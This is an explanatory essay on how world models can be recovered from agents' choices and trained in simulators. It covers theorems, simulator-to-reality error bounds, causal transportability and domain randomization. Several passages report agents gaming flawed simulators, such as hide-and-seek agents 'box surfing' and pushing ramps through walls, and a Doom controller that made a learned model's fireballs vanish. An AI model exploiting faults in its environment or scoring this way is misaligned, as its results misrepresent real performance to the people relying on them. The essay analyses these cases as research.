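An agent that reliably achieves many different goals must have information about what its actions do. Two theorems make this precise by describing how to extract that information from the agent's choices alone.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a bet, which cannot affect the environment. The agent must decide almost as well as possible under a large set of known interventions on the environment, including random mixtures of them, and the person questioning it must know the payoffs. That person can then infer the causal links among the variables that affect the payoff, along with their probabilities, from the agent's decisions. This holds for almost all environments in which changing the probabilities can change the best decision.

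Suppose one simulated cup in five has a rubber foot, so that a push near the rim tips a cup with probability *p* = 0.2. The agent bets at even odds on whether the cup will tip or slide. With probability *q*, the experimenter knocks the cup over regardless of the push, so the total probability of tipping is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. A good agent bets on a slide until this total passes one half, then switches. If the agent switches at *q* = 0.375, the experimenter can set the total equal to one half and solve for *p*, which gives 0.2.

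When the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem does not apply to the agent that pushes the cups, because its pushes change what happens next.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do affect the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can always observe the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent has a deterministic policy and accepts goals made of up to *n* subgoals. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

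To recover the probability that a push tips a cup, the researcher gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can start by moving left and then push 20 fresh cups near the rim with at most *k* of them tipping. Or it can start by moving right and then push 20 cups with more than *k* tipping. The first move commits the agent to one of the two. (The kind of foot is not part of the state here and counts as chance.)

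With *k* = 3, more than three cups will tip with probability 0.59, so a perfect agent moves right. With *k* = 4, at most four will tip with probability 0.63, so it moves left. The researcher raises *k* from zero until the first move changes, at *k* = 4, and estimates the tipping probability as (4 − ½)/20 = 0.175. With 200 cups, the move changes at *k* = 40 and the estimate is 0.1975. Since the researcher needs only the first move, the agent never has to carry out the goal, even in the simulator.

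If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A goal with 20 cups has 41 subgoals, one for the first move and two for each cup. If δ is 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.2 can be off by at most 0.094. With 2,000 cups, the maximum error falls to 0.0094. But for an accident that happens once in a thousand pushes, the maximum error with 20 cups is 0.0075, more than seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the assumptions even if it has learned very little about rare accidents.

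A counterpart to the theorem shows that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. So this method works on agents that can pursue long sequences of subgoals, which are also the agents that worry people most.

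### What the theorems leave open

The 2025 theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent has a world model, but a world model can exist without an agent, as the paper's experiment shows. The researchers generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, took up to 10,000 random steps in it, and fitted a world model to the results. They then added a planner to make an agent and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. With 10,000 steps of data and long goals, the average error was 0.031, compared with 0.155 when the agent had learned from 500 steps.

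This is a fair test of the recovery procedure, which has no access to the agent's internal model. The procedure worked fairly well even when the agent failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem's assumptions rule out. Making the goals longer than about 100 trials hardly reduced the error, presumably because the agent's model limited the accuracy by then. But the researchers had put the world model in the agent themselves, and random actions had been enough to produce it.

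This method would be much harder to use in larger environments. Even this small one has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of questions. A robot with a camera has far too many states for that. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The result still holds for agents that choose at random and for environments whose state is partly hidden, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough for deterministic agents in fully observed environments.

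In the version with hidden states, however, the goals refer to the true states. The researcher could ask for a rubber-footed cup to tip even though the agent cannot see the foot, and the agent might succeed without knowing that it had. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if speed mattered, because an agent can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first choice.

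The gap between the two theorems is a more serious problem for a predictor that has to leave the simulator. Richens and colleagues point out that handling new goals in one environment takes less knowledge than handling changes to the environment. Transition probabilities describe how often two things change together, but they don't necessarily show which one causes the other. An agent trained in a single simulator can be excellent at every goal there without the causal knowledge it would need in a kitchen that works differently.

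### What disappears with the agent

Neither method gives reliable results for places the agent never visited. A predictor trained on the log has to extrapolate there, as GameNGen does. The recovery procedure still returns a number, but an agent that has learned nothing about those places won't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the number is no better than a guess.

The log has the advantage of keeping things the agent saw but never learned, including the mistakes it made early in training. But if the agent began as a language model, questioning it may reveal things it learned before its training in the simulator that never affected its actions there and so are not in the log.

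Untried actions are a problem even in familiar places. An agent trained only to deliver cups upright could leave the same gap in its log as the careful operator did. Querying the agent would not fill the gap, since it can do its job perfectly without having learned when a cup tips. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by requiring the agent to be good at goals that include tipping cups on purpose. Developers using the method must train the agent to do many things that nobody would want done in a real kitchen.

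Cleaning a log can also create gaps in it. The Qwen team removed recordings from phones, websites and desktops in which an action had changed nothing, usually because the system was slow, so that the model would not learn to copy the previous screen. But sometimes an action has no effect even when the system is working normally, and a model trained on few such examples may predict changes too often.

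Discarding the agent also loses its skill in choosing actions, which better data would not prevent. GPT-4o completed only 35% of its tasks in SciWorld, yet a model trained on its logs predicted 98.6% of the environment's responses. Failed attempts still show what actions do, so an agent can produce the data for an excellent predictor without being good at its tasks. But accurate predictions do not identify a good next action, so something else has to propose actions before the model can predict their results.

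A planner can do this in principle because, as Richens and colleagues note, an accurate world model contains enough information to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further interaction. The difficulty is computation, as it was for the program that had the source code of every AutumnBench world. A planner has to search through action sequences, while a trained policy outputs an action directly. Deleting the agent discards the result of a long search, some of which the planner has to repeat for every new task.

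A predictor can also improve another agent's choices. In WebShop, a purchase ends the episode and the agent cannot undo it. Li and colleagues let agents use the predictor to check whether a purchase would succeed before making it, though the agents still had to find the product themselves. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% with up to ten checks, and GPT-5's rose from 51.0% to 53.3%. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty.

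Most people who build these models want them for agents. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should learn mostly inside a world model and act in reality only occasionally, to collect data and test what they have learned. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that newer systems separate predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions less clearly. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the world model itself runs as an agent, assisted by a program that tracks the environment's state.

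The Qwen team used its predictor as a simulator to train agents, which did better than agents trained only in real environments. The team also used the predictor as the starting point for a new agent. This improved results on seven benchmarks, even though world-model training had scored only the predictor's predictions of the environment's responses. Anyone who has a good predictor can therefore use it to make another agent, without access to the original agent or simulator.

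## How simulator errors become prediction errors

Most of the accuracy figures so far compare a predictor with the simulator or game that produced its data. Anyone who uses the predictor in a kitchen needs to know how well it matches the kitchen. Let *p* be the predictor's probabilities for the next observation, *s* the simulator's and *w* the real world's. The total variation distance between two probability distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It satisfies

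TV(p, w) ≤ TV(p, s) + TV(s, w).

Training on simulated data reduces TV(p, s), the distance between the predictor and the simulator, but doesn't change TV(s, w), the distance between the simulator and the world. Once the predictor matches the simulator, its predictions about the world are as wrong as the simulator's. They will also be confident, and more simulated pushes won't reveal the error.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a particular policy does in the two. A policy that pushes every cup at 2 cm delivers both smooth and rubber-footed cups, so its performance gap can be zero even if the simulator's friction is badly wrong. Roboticists can therefore use an inaccurate simulator if the policy they train in it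 tolerates the inaccuracy. This is less help when training a predictor, because its users may ask about a push that no careful policy would make.

### Which errors tuning can fix

The simplest error is a wrong number. Suppose the friction coefficient of a rubber foot is 0.8 and a programmer enters 0.75. For a cup with a base radius of 3 cm, the height above which a push tips the cup is then 4 cm in the simulator instead of 3.75 cm. The simulator is wrong only about pushes between those two heights. If push heights are spread evenly from 2 to 9 cm, that is 3.6% of the pushes on rubber-footed cups.

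Developers can correct a simulator's parameters through system identification, in which they measure how the real system behaves and adjust the parameters until the simulator matches it. They may have to repeat this, because friction and stiffness change as parts wear and warm up. They can also shorten the simulator's time step, which reduces the error from computing continuous motion in jumps but requires more computation.

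Tuning a simulator's parameters doesn't help if the simulator lacks a mechanism that affects the result. For example, real friction varies with speed. Suppose the rubber foot has a coefficient of 0.8 when the arm pushes at a slow, steady speed and 0.5 at a faster one. At a height of 5 cm, the slow push tips the cup and the fast one slides it. A simulator with a single coefficient of any value gives the same result for both pushes.

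The mechanisms that simulators most often leave out involve motors and contact. In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and in exact proportion. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a real motor lags, has dead zones in which small commands do nothing, and loses torque when the battery voltage drops. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter commands in ways that the robot's owner cannot inspect. When objects touch, simulators replace their deforming surfaces with a few contact points and a simplified law of friction, which can produce forces that would not occur between real objects.

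*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works, concludes that the hardest simulator errors are structural ones like these. In one case it describes, researchers replaced the motor equations in a simulator of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a learned neural network. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real robot without further training and could get it back on its feet after a fall. With another four-legged robot, randomly varying the simulated physics was not enough until researchers also improved the motor model.

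Tuning a simulator's parameters can also hide a mechanism that the simulator lacks. A real arm with a delayed motor starts moving late, much as a heavier arm would. If the simulator omits this delay, a developer can raise the simulated arm's mass until its movements match the recordings, but this introduces new errors when the arm has to carry something or stop suddenly. A good fit to measurements is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate under conditions unlike those measured.

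Errors in simulated sensor images cause a different problem, because the predictor has to infer the state of the real world from sensor images. Many simulators use an ideal pinhole camera, without lens flare or the distortion that appears when a camera records a moving object line by line. A developer can tune the random noise in a simulated depth sensor, but a real one also leaves holes at the edges of objects, and simulating those requires a model of how the sensor works. Realistic rendering has narrowed the gap between simulated and real images but hasn't closed it. He and Xu report on SplatSim, which replaces the simulator's renderer with reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained in it succeeded in 86% of real-world attempts on average, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

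Finally, some situations are missing from the simulations, such as a wet table, a cup full of coffee or a child who grabs the cup. The simulator has no parameter for the child's grip, so there is nothing to tune. The predictor will still produce a prediction by extrapolating from dry tables and empty cups. People are especially hard to simulate, and simulated people usually follow fixed movement patterns with a few basic reactions to the robot.

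Some errors would remain even in a simulator with all the right equations. In turbulent air, a tiny difference in the starting conditions soon leads to a very different flow, so no simulator can reproduce a particular gust. A predictor can still be correct about gusts by giving each outcome its true probability.

### How an error grows

A prediction about a long sequence of actions has many chances to go wrong. Suppose a rollout in the predictor has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what would really happen, and never recovers once it does. The probability that the rollout is still right falls below one half after 69 steps, and is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100.

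Real errors are often not independent, because an image predictor like GameNGen bases new frames on earlier ones, including their mistakes. *WoVR* (2026), which describes a method for training robots inside a learned world model, lists this feedback as one of the main reasons such models produce sequences that look plausible but are physically impossible. In contact tasks, a small error can also suddenly become a large one. If the predictor places the gripper at a height of 3.6 cm instead of 3.9 cm, it predicts that a cup will slide when the cup will actually tip, and every later prediction is about the wrong situation.

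The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, relates errors at single steps to errors about whole tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The value of a policy, V, is its expected total reward when a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. The largest possible value is V_max = 1/(1 − γ). If the model's probabilities for the next state are never further than ε from the true ones in total variation, and its rewards are correct, then the value that the model predicts for any policy, V̂, satisfies

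|V − V̂| ≤ γεV_max/(1 − γ).

At each time step, the model misplaces at most ε of the probability, which can change the value of what follows by at most γεV_max. The discounted sum of these errors over all time steps is at most γεV_max/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, which is useful. When γ = 0.99, the agent looks about ten times further ahead and the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. The lemma is then consistent with the model predicting a nearly perfect result for a policy that achieves almost nothing.

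Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the danger. The lemma's proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. But probability that has already gone to the wrong place cannot go wrong again. The predicted and true distributions still share at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of their probability after *t* steps, which is the 37% from before. With correct rewards, the best possible bound is

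|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 49.7 out of 100 in the second case.

A small error in a model's transition probabilities can cause a large error in its predicted values. For example, suppose a robot carries a cup and receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the cup is upright. The real robot never drops it. In the model, the robot drops the cup with probability 0.01 at each step and can never pick it up again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the predicted value is 50.3.

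Now suppose the robot picks up a dropped cup on the next step, both in the model and in reality. The model makes the same 1% error as before, but its prediction rises to 99.0 because a drop now removes only one step's reward instead of all the rewards that would have followed.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Error allowed by the simulation lemma | 0.9 | 99 |
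| Error allowed by Lobel and Parr's bound | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| Error if the robot can pick the cup up | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The worst case requires a mistake that is permanent, loses as much reward as possible and is equally likely at every step. In most tasks, mistakes do less damage, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The lemma also defines ε as the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent never reaches.

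*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version, with one term for the model's error on the data and another for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated. This version fits the pipeline better because a predictor trained on the exploring agent's log may be accurate on average over that log, but the guarantee weakens as the predictor's users choose actions the agent would not have chosen.

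### When an effect carries over to another setting

Some simulator errors can be corrected without anyone pushing a real cup. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a causal effect measured by experiment in one setting can validly be applied in another, where people can only observe. They call such an effect transportable. In their examples, a researcher wants to use the results of medical trials in Los Angeles in New York. Here, the experiments take place in the simulator and the kitchen is the target.

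The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher adds a node S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. By leaving out an arrow from S to a variable, the researcher assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. The effect is transportable if the diagram, the experiments in the first setting and the observations in the second are together enough to determine its value in the second setting.

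Suppose the simulator and the kitchen differ only in how many cups have rubber feet:

```
S → foot → outcome ← height
```

The effect of a rim push is transportable, because S has no arrow to the outcome. A rubber-footed cup behaves the same way in both settings, so it is enough to combine the simulator's result for each kind of foot with the kitchen's share of that kind. With an asterisk for the kitchen,

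P*(tip | do(rim)) = Σ_f P(tip | do(rim), f) · P*(f) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Half the cups in the simulator had rubber feet, so the answer there was 0.5. To correct it, someone only has to turn the real cups over and count how many have rubber feet.

Now suppose the kitchen table may be so slippery that even rubber slides on it:

```
foot → outcome ← height
          ↑
          S
```

The only data from the kitchen are recordings of the careful operator, and they do not show the cups' feet. The operator's choices add an arrow from the foot to the height in the causal diagram, and every cup in the recordings slides. A fifth of the cups would tip when pushed near the rim if the table is ordinary, but none would if it is slippery. The simulator's data and the recordings are the same in both cases, so no calculation can tell which table is in the kitchen, and the effect is not transportable.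 Finding out requires pushing a rubber-footed cup near the rim, or at least measuring the table's friction.

A developer can sometimes calculate the real effect despite the arrow from S to the outcome. If the recordings contained the variables needed for backdoor adjustment, the recordings would be enough to calculate it without the simulator.

A subtler problem arises when the predictor relies on a sign of the cause instead of the cause itself. Suppose rubber feet make a cup tip when its rim is pushed, and nine out of ten red cups in the simulator have them because of how an artist designed them. The predictor will learn that a rim push tips a red cup with probability 0.9. In a kitchen where colour has nothing to do with feet, the probability is 0.2 for red cups, as it is for all the others. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with language skills as a sign of age. Two people with the same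 skills in different cities may be of very different ages, so a treatment whose effect depends on age will affect them differently. A predictor that works from camera images constantly depends on such signs.

Pearl and Bareinboim also stress that data alone cannot show which diagram is right. Two diagrams can fit the same observations and require different corrections. Drawing the arrows from S requires knowing how the simulator differs from the world, and that knowledge has to come from outside the simulator.

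*A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) reports success with a more modest transfer, which keeps only the arrows of a causal diagram learned in simulation. The researchers learned the diagram from simulated conferences, with an hour of data per scenario. It links time and place to crowding, crowding and obstacles to the robot's speed, and speed to battery use. They then estimated all the probabilities again from a short period of observation in the new setting. Two minutes were enough to adapt the model to a simulated airport, and the robot also navigated a real poster session and a social event.

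Every probability comes from the new setting, so the simulator contributes only the knowledge of which variables affect which. Castri and colleagues expect even this knowledge to fail if a variable missing from the diagram matters, such as the battery's temperature, or if people start to block the robot on purpose. A later extension, *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), covers learners that can also act in the target setting, where the goal is to waste as few actions as possible.

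### How optimisation finds the faults

The simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.75 was wrong about only 3.6% of pushes on rubber-footed cups. Suppose a planner uses it to find the highest safe push, so that the arm clears a plate on the table. The planner chooses a height just below 4 cm, and every real rubber-footed cup tips over. The planner had no information about the simulator's error, but it compared heights by their predicted results, and the error made unsafe heights look best.

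Purely random errors have the same effect. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. With 10 plans, the model overestimates the value of the best-looking one by 1.5σ on average. With 1,000 plans the average overestimate is 3.2σ, and with a million it is 4.9σ. A more thorough search therefore makes the chosen plan's predicted value less reliable, even though the model is the same.

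Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose judging a learned simulator by the policy whose value it gets most wrong instead of by its average error. They prove that finding this policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with the model's error as the reward. Computing that reward requires data from the real environment.

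Agents also find faults in hand-written physics engines. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders built shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders locked the ramps in place, the seekers moved a box next to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that this "box surfing" was possible because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them.

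Discovering such faults can be useful because researchers can then correct the simulator, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes many similar cases in which they did. But one correction may not be enough. In one project, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists corrected the model, but the search found another arrangement that broke the laws of physics, and they gave up the collaboration. They could see at a glance that these results were nonsense, but the errors caused by a slightly low friction coefficient are much harder to notice.

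Learned simulators are at least as easy to exploit. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018), in a paper also titled *World Models*, recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a world model on the recordings, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model, scoring it by the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed, but these tricks don't work in the actual game.

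Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The controller reached situations that were rare in random play, where the model was often wrong. It also received the model's internal state as input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. To counter this, they raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the model's predictions more random.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
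|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect scores in the model did no better in the game than a player that moved at random, which averaged 210. The lowest temperature is an extreme case, because the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the controller did. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the model.

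Raising the temperature suits a policy better than a predictor. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, while 1.15 deliberately distorts them to make the fireballs less predictable. This produced a better player, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where a fireball will land.

In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues warn that a world model trained in the usual way, to give the data the highest possible probability, may settle on one explanation when several fit equally well. It will then sometimes be confidently wrong, and an optimiser will find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Suppose one theory predicts that a fast push near the rim will slide the cup, another predicts that it will tip the cup, and the data favour neither. A model that has settled on the first theory assigns probability 1 to sliding, so a planner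 goes ahead with the push. The Scientist AI would average the two theories and assign probability one half, so the push would no longer look certain to work.

Averaging helps only if some plausible theory disagrees with the faulty one. In the pipeline, every record comes from the same simulator, so the data will count against any theory that differs from the simulator's code, including the true one. LawZero's step of recording the source of each statement might avoid this problem. The record "the simulator computed that the cup slid" is true even when the simulator is wrong, and it leaves open what a real cup would do. But then simulated pushes improve predictions about real cups only to the extent that the predictor has other grounds for treating the simulator as accurate.

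### Whether a pure predictor escapes

A predictor that learns only to match its records gains nothing from a simulator's faults, because it receives no reward for surviving fireballs or hiding ramps. The consequence invariance that Bengio and colleagues require in their 2026 paper also protects against bad incentives, but not against errors already in the data. In its passage on false treasures, the 2025 paper also warns that training a predictor on a model's simulations can amplify rare errors.

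Suppose the exploring agent is one of the hiders. Its log will contain thousands of ramps passing through walls, because that is how it wins. A predictor trained on the log will learn that a ramp pushed into a corner at a certain angle disappears. If it learns the angle precisely, its predictions will be wrong about real ramps only at that angle. If it learns the pattern only roughly, it may also predict that ramps disappear in corners where even the simulator would have stopped them.

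A predictor trained on random pushes would have few or no examples of these events. It would probably predict that the wall stops the ramp, as walls stop everything else in its data, which is correct for real walls. In this case, better exploration makes the predictor more accurate about the simulator but less accurate about the world.

Removing the agent's task only partly solves the problem. An agent like Plan2Explore seeks out situations where its networks' predictions disagree, so it is likely to repeat a fault that makes a ramp vanish. It stops once the predictions agree, whereas an agent that wins by removing ramps will continue. The exploring agent's log should therefore contain fewer faults and more ordinary events. The winning agent's log also has gaps, as does the log of any agent with a single goal.

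Developers could delete the records of vanishing ramps, but only after someone recognises them as faults. They could also stop the agent from reading the simulator's internal state, which would remove one of the advantages Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had.

Even a predictor trained on clean data makes errors, and they matter more when someone uses its predictions to choose an action. A person who asks about ten pushes and picks the most promising one is, like a planner, selecting partly for errors that make a push look better than it is. Picking the best of ten exaggerates the expected result much less than picking the best of a million, so a pure predictor used carefully is safer than an agent trained against it. This assumes that the errors are all of similar size. If one of the ten pushes involves a fault as large as the vanishing ramp, the person may well pick that push.

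## Training across many simulators: domain randomization

Developers who don't know the friction of a real table don't have to bet on a single value. They can train the predictor in many simulators with different values. Suppose a robot shoves a box, which leaves the gripper at speed *v* and slides until friction stops it. With a coefficient of friction μ and *g* = 9.81 m/s², it slides a distance of

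d = v²/(2μg).

If a box starts sliding at 1 m/s, a simulator with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5 computes that it travels 10.2 cm. If the real value of μ is 0.3, the box slides 17.0 cm, and a predictor that matches the simulator perfectly underestimates the distance by 6.8 cm. If the developers instead vary μ from 0.2 to 0.8, the simulated distances range from 25.5 cm down to 6.4 cm, and the training data include boxes that behave like the real one.

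Roboticists call this domain randomization. If ξ stands for all the parameters that vary, the algorithm is:

1. Choose a distribution p(ξ), usually by giving each parameter a range in which all values are equally likely.
2. Draw a value of ξ and keep it for one episode.
3. Let the exploring agent act in the simulator with that ξ, and record the observations and actions but not ξ.
4. Train on the records from many episodes, then go back to step 2.

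For a predictor, training minimises the same loss as before, now averaged over simulators:

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ −log p_θ(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) ].

Most roboticists use the method to train policies, in which case step 4 raises the policy's average reward over all values of ξ.

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies features such as texture and lighting, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. The colour of a table has no effect on how far a box slides across it, so varying the colour teaches a predictor to ignore it. Random colours would also correct the earlier mistake about red cups, because rubber feet would be equally common under cups of every colour. Friction does affect how far the box slides, so varying it teaches the predictor to predict a range of distances until something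 reveals the friction.

Training for the best average result can hide bad results in a few simulators. Suppose the table ends 30 cm away, and the policy's reward is the distance the box slides, or zero if it falls off. If μ is spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, a speed of 1.32 m/s gives the highest average reward, 14.7 cm, but the box falls off in 16% of the simulators. Maximising the worst result instead gives a speed of 1.08 m/s. At that speed the box never falls off and still slides 13.9 cm on average.

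As He and Xu explain, a method called EPOpt lies between these extremes because it maximises the average reward over only the worst simulators. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning instead trains a second agent, which applies forces to make the first one fail. This caution is useful when failure has serious consequences, but otherwise it lowers performance needlessly. It suits a predictor less well, because training mainly on slippery tables would make the predictor overestimate how often boxes fall off. It is probably better to train a predictor for accurate probabilities and let the people who use them decide how much risk to take.

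### Random appearance

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks only on simulated images to locate simple objects on a table from a single webcam image. They randomized each scene rather than trying to make it realistic, varying the lights, moving the camera slightly, adding up to ten distracting objects, and covering every surface with random plain colours, gradients or checks. On 480 real images of eight shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

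The networks handled the kinds of variation they had seen in training. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of the training images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

In a later OpenAI project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate a cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Without randomized appearance, the average orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, which is no better than guessing. With randomization, it was 7° in simulation and 8° on real images. Comparing orientation errors only in simulation would therefore have favored the network that failed on real images.

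These experiments are unusually relevant to a deployed predictor because the researchers compared a model's output with measurements instead of counting a robot's successes. But the networks only estimated an object's position and did not have to predict what an action would do to the object.

### Random physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 parameters, often widely. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5, and each joint's damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times its default. They then ran the policies on a real arm with no further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

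| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 91% | 89% of 28 trials |
| Sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% of 20 trials |
| Sees only the current state | 83% | 67% of 12 trials |
| Sees only the current state, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% of 10 trials |

Randomization clearly helped. The benefit of memory on the real arm is less certain, since 67% of 12 trials is only eight successes. The success rate of the policy with memory fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed delay between actions in training, to 25% without simulated sensor noise, and to 48% with fixed puck friction. The policy also succeeded in 91% of trials when the researchers attached a bag of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

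OpenAI used the same approach for a robot hand that turned a block to requested orientations. The researchers spent months adjusting the ranges manually, and Akkaya and colleagues later automated this work. Each parameter starts at a single value. For training the policy, this value is based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to an edge of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy. It moves that edge outwards if the average result of several such tests is above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average is below a lower one. The ranges therefore widen as the policy learns to cope with them.

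With manually chosen randomization ranges, a policy averaged 42.5 consecutive block rotations in simulation, out of a possible 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, another policy averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The policy that trained longest, with the widest ranges, averaged 32.0 on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran a policy from their earlier project, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, presumably because the hand had changed in the meantime. This suggests that a range that covers a real machine may no longer cover it after repairs and wear.

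They then trained the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience with random physics. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy only carried them out. The test sequence was 43 face turns and flips of the whole cube. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. This policy read the angles of the faces from sensors inside a modified cube. Using cameras alone, it never completed the sequence and got halfway twice.

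### How memory identifies the simulator

Consider all the simulated records in which a box leaves the gripper at 1 m/s and stops after 17 cm. Nearly all of them come from simulators in which μ is close to 0.3. Whatever happens next in those records is therefore what happens when μ is close to 0.3. A model minimises its loss by matching these frequencies, so the best possible predictor satisfies

p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = ∫ p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, ξ) · p(ξ | h_t) dξ.

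Its prediction is an average over all the simulators, weighted by how probable each one is given the history. The weights follow Bayes' rule:

p(ξ | h_t) ∝ p(ξ) · Π_{k<t} p(o_{k+1} | h_k, a_k, ξ).

Nobody has to program this rule. A network with memory can learn to approximate it because doing so improves its predictions.

Before the first push, the weights are the distribution that the developers chose. For a push at 1 m/s, the predicted distance ranges from 6.4 to 25.5 cm, with an average of 11.8 cm, and the probability of a slide of 17 cm or more is one in six. Suppose the real box slides 17.0 cm, and the sensor's measurements have a standard error of 0.5 cm. The estimated friction coefficient becomes 0.30, give or take 0.01. This one push narrows the prediction for a push at 2 m/s from a range of 25 to 102 cm to 68 cm, give or take 2 cm, without changing any of the network's parameters.

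If the agent chose its actions using only the history, the terms for those choices cancel in Bayes' rule. If it can read the random parameters μ from the simulator's memory, the terms don't cancel, and its choices confound the predictor as before. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying μ during training to the network that evaluated the policy's actions, but not to the policy itself.

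Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that their policy was identifying its simulator. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 5.6 seconds to make its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds per flip after many flips. Part of this improvement came from having the cube in a better position. But when the researchers erased the policy's memory in the middle of a trial, the flips became slower and then sped up again. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial its predictions were no better than chance, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass has less effect on turning the faces.

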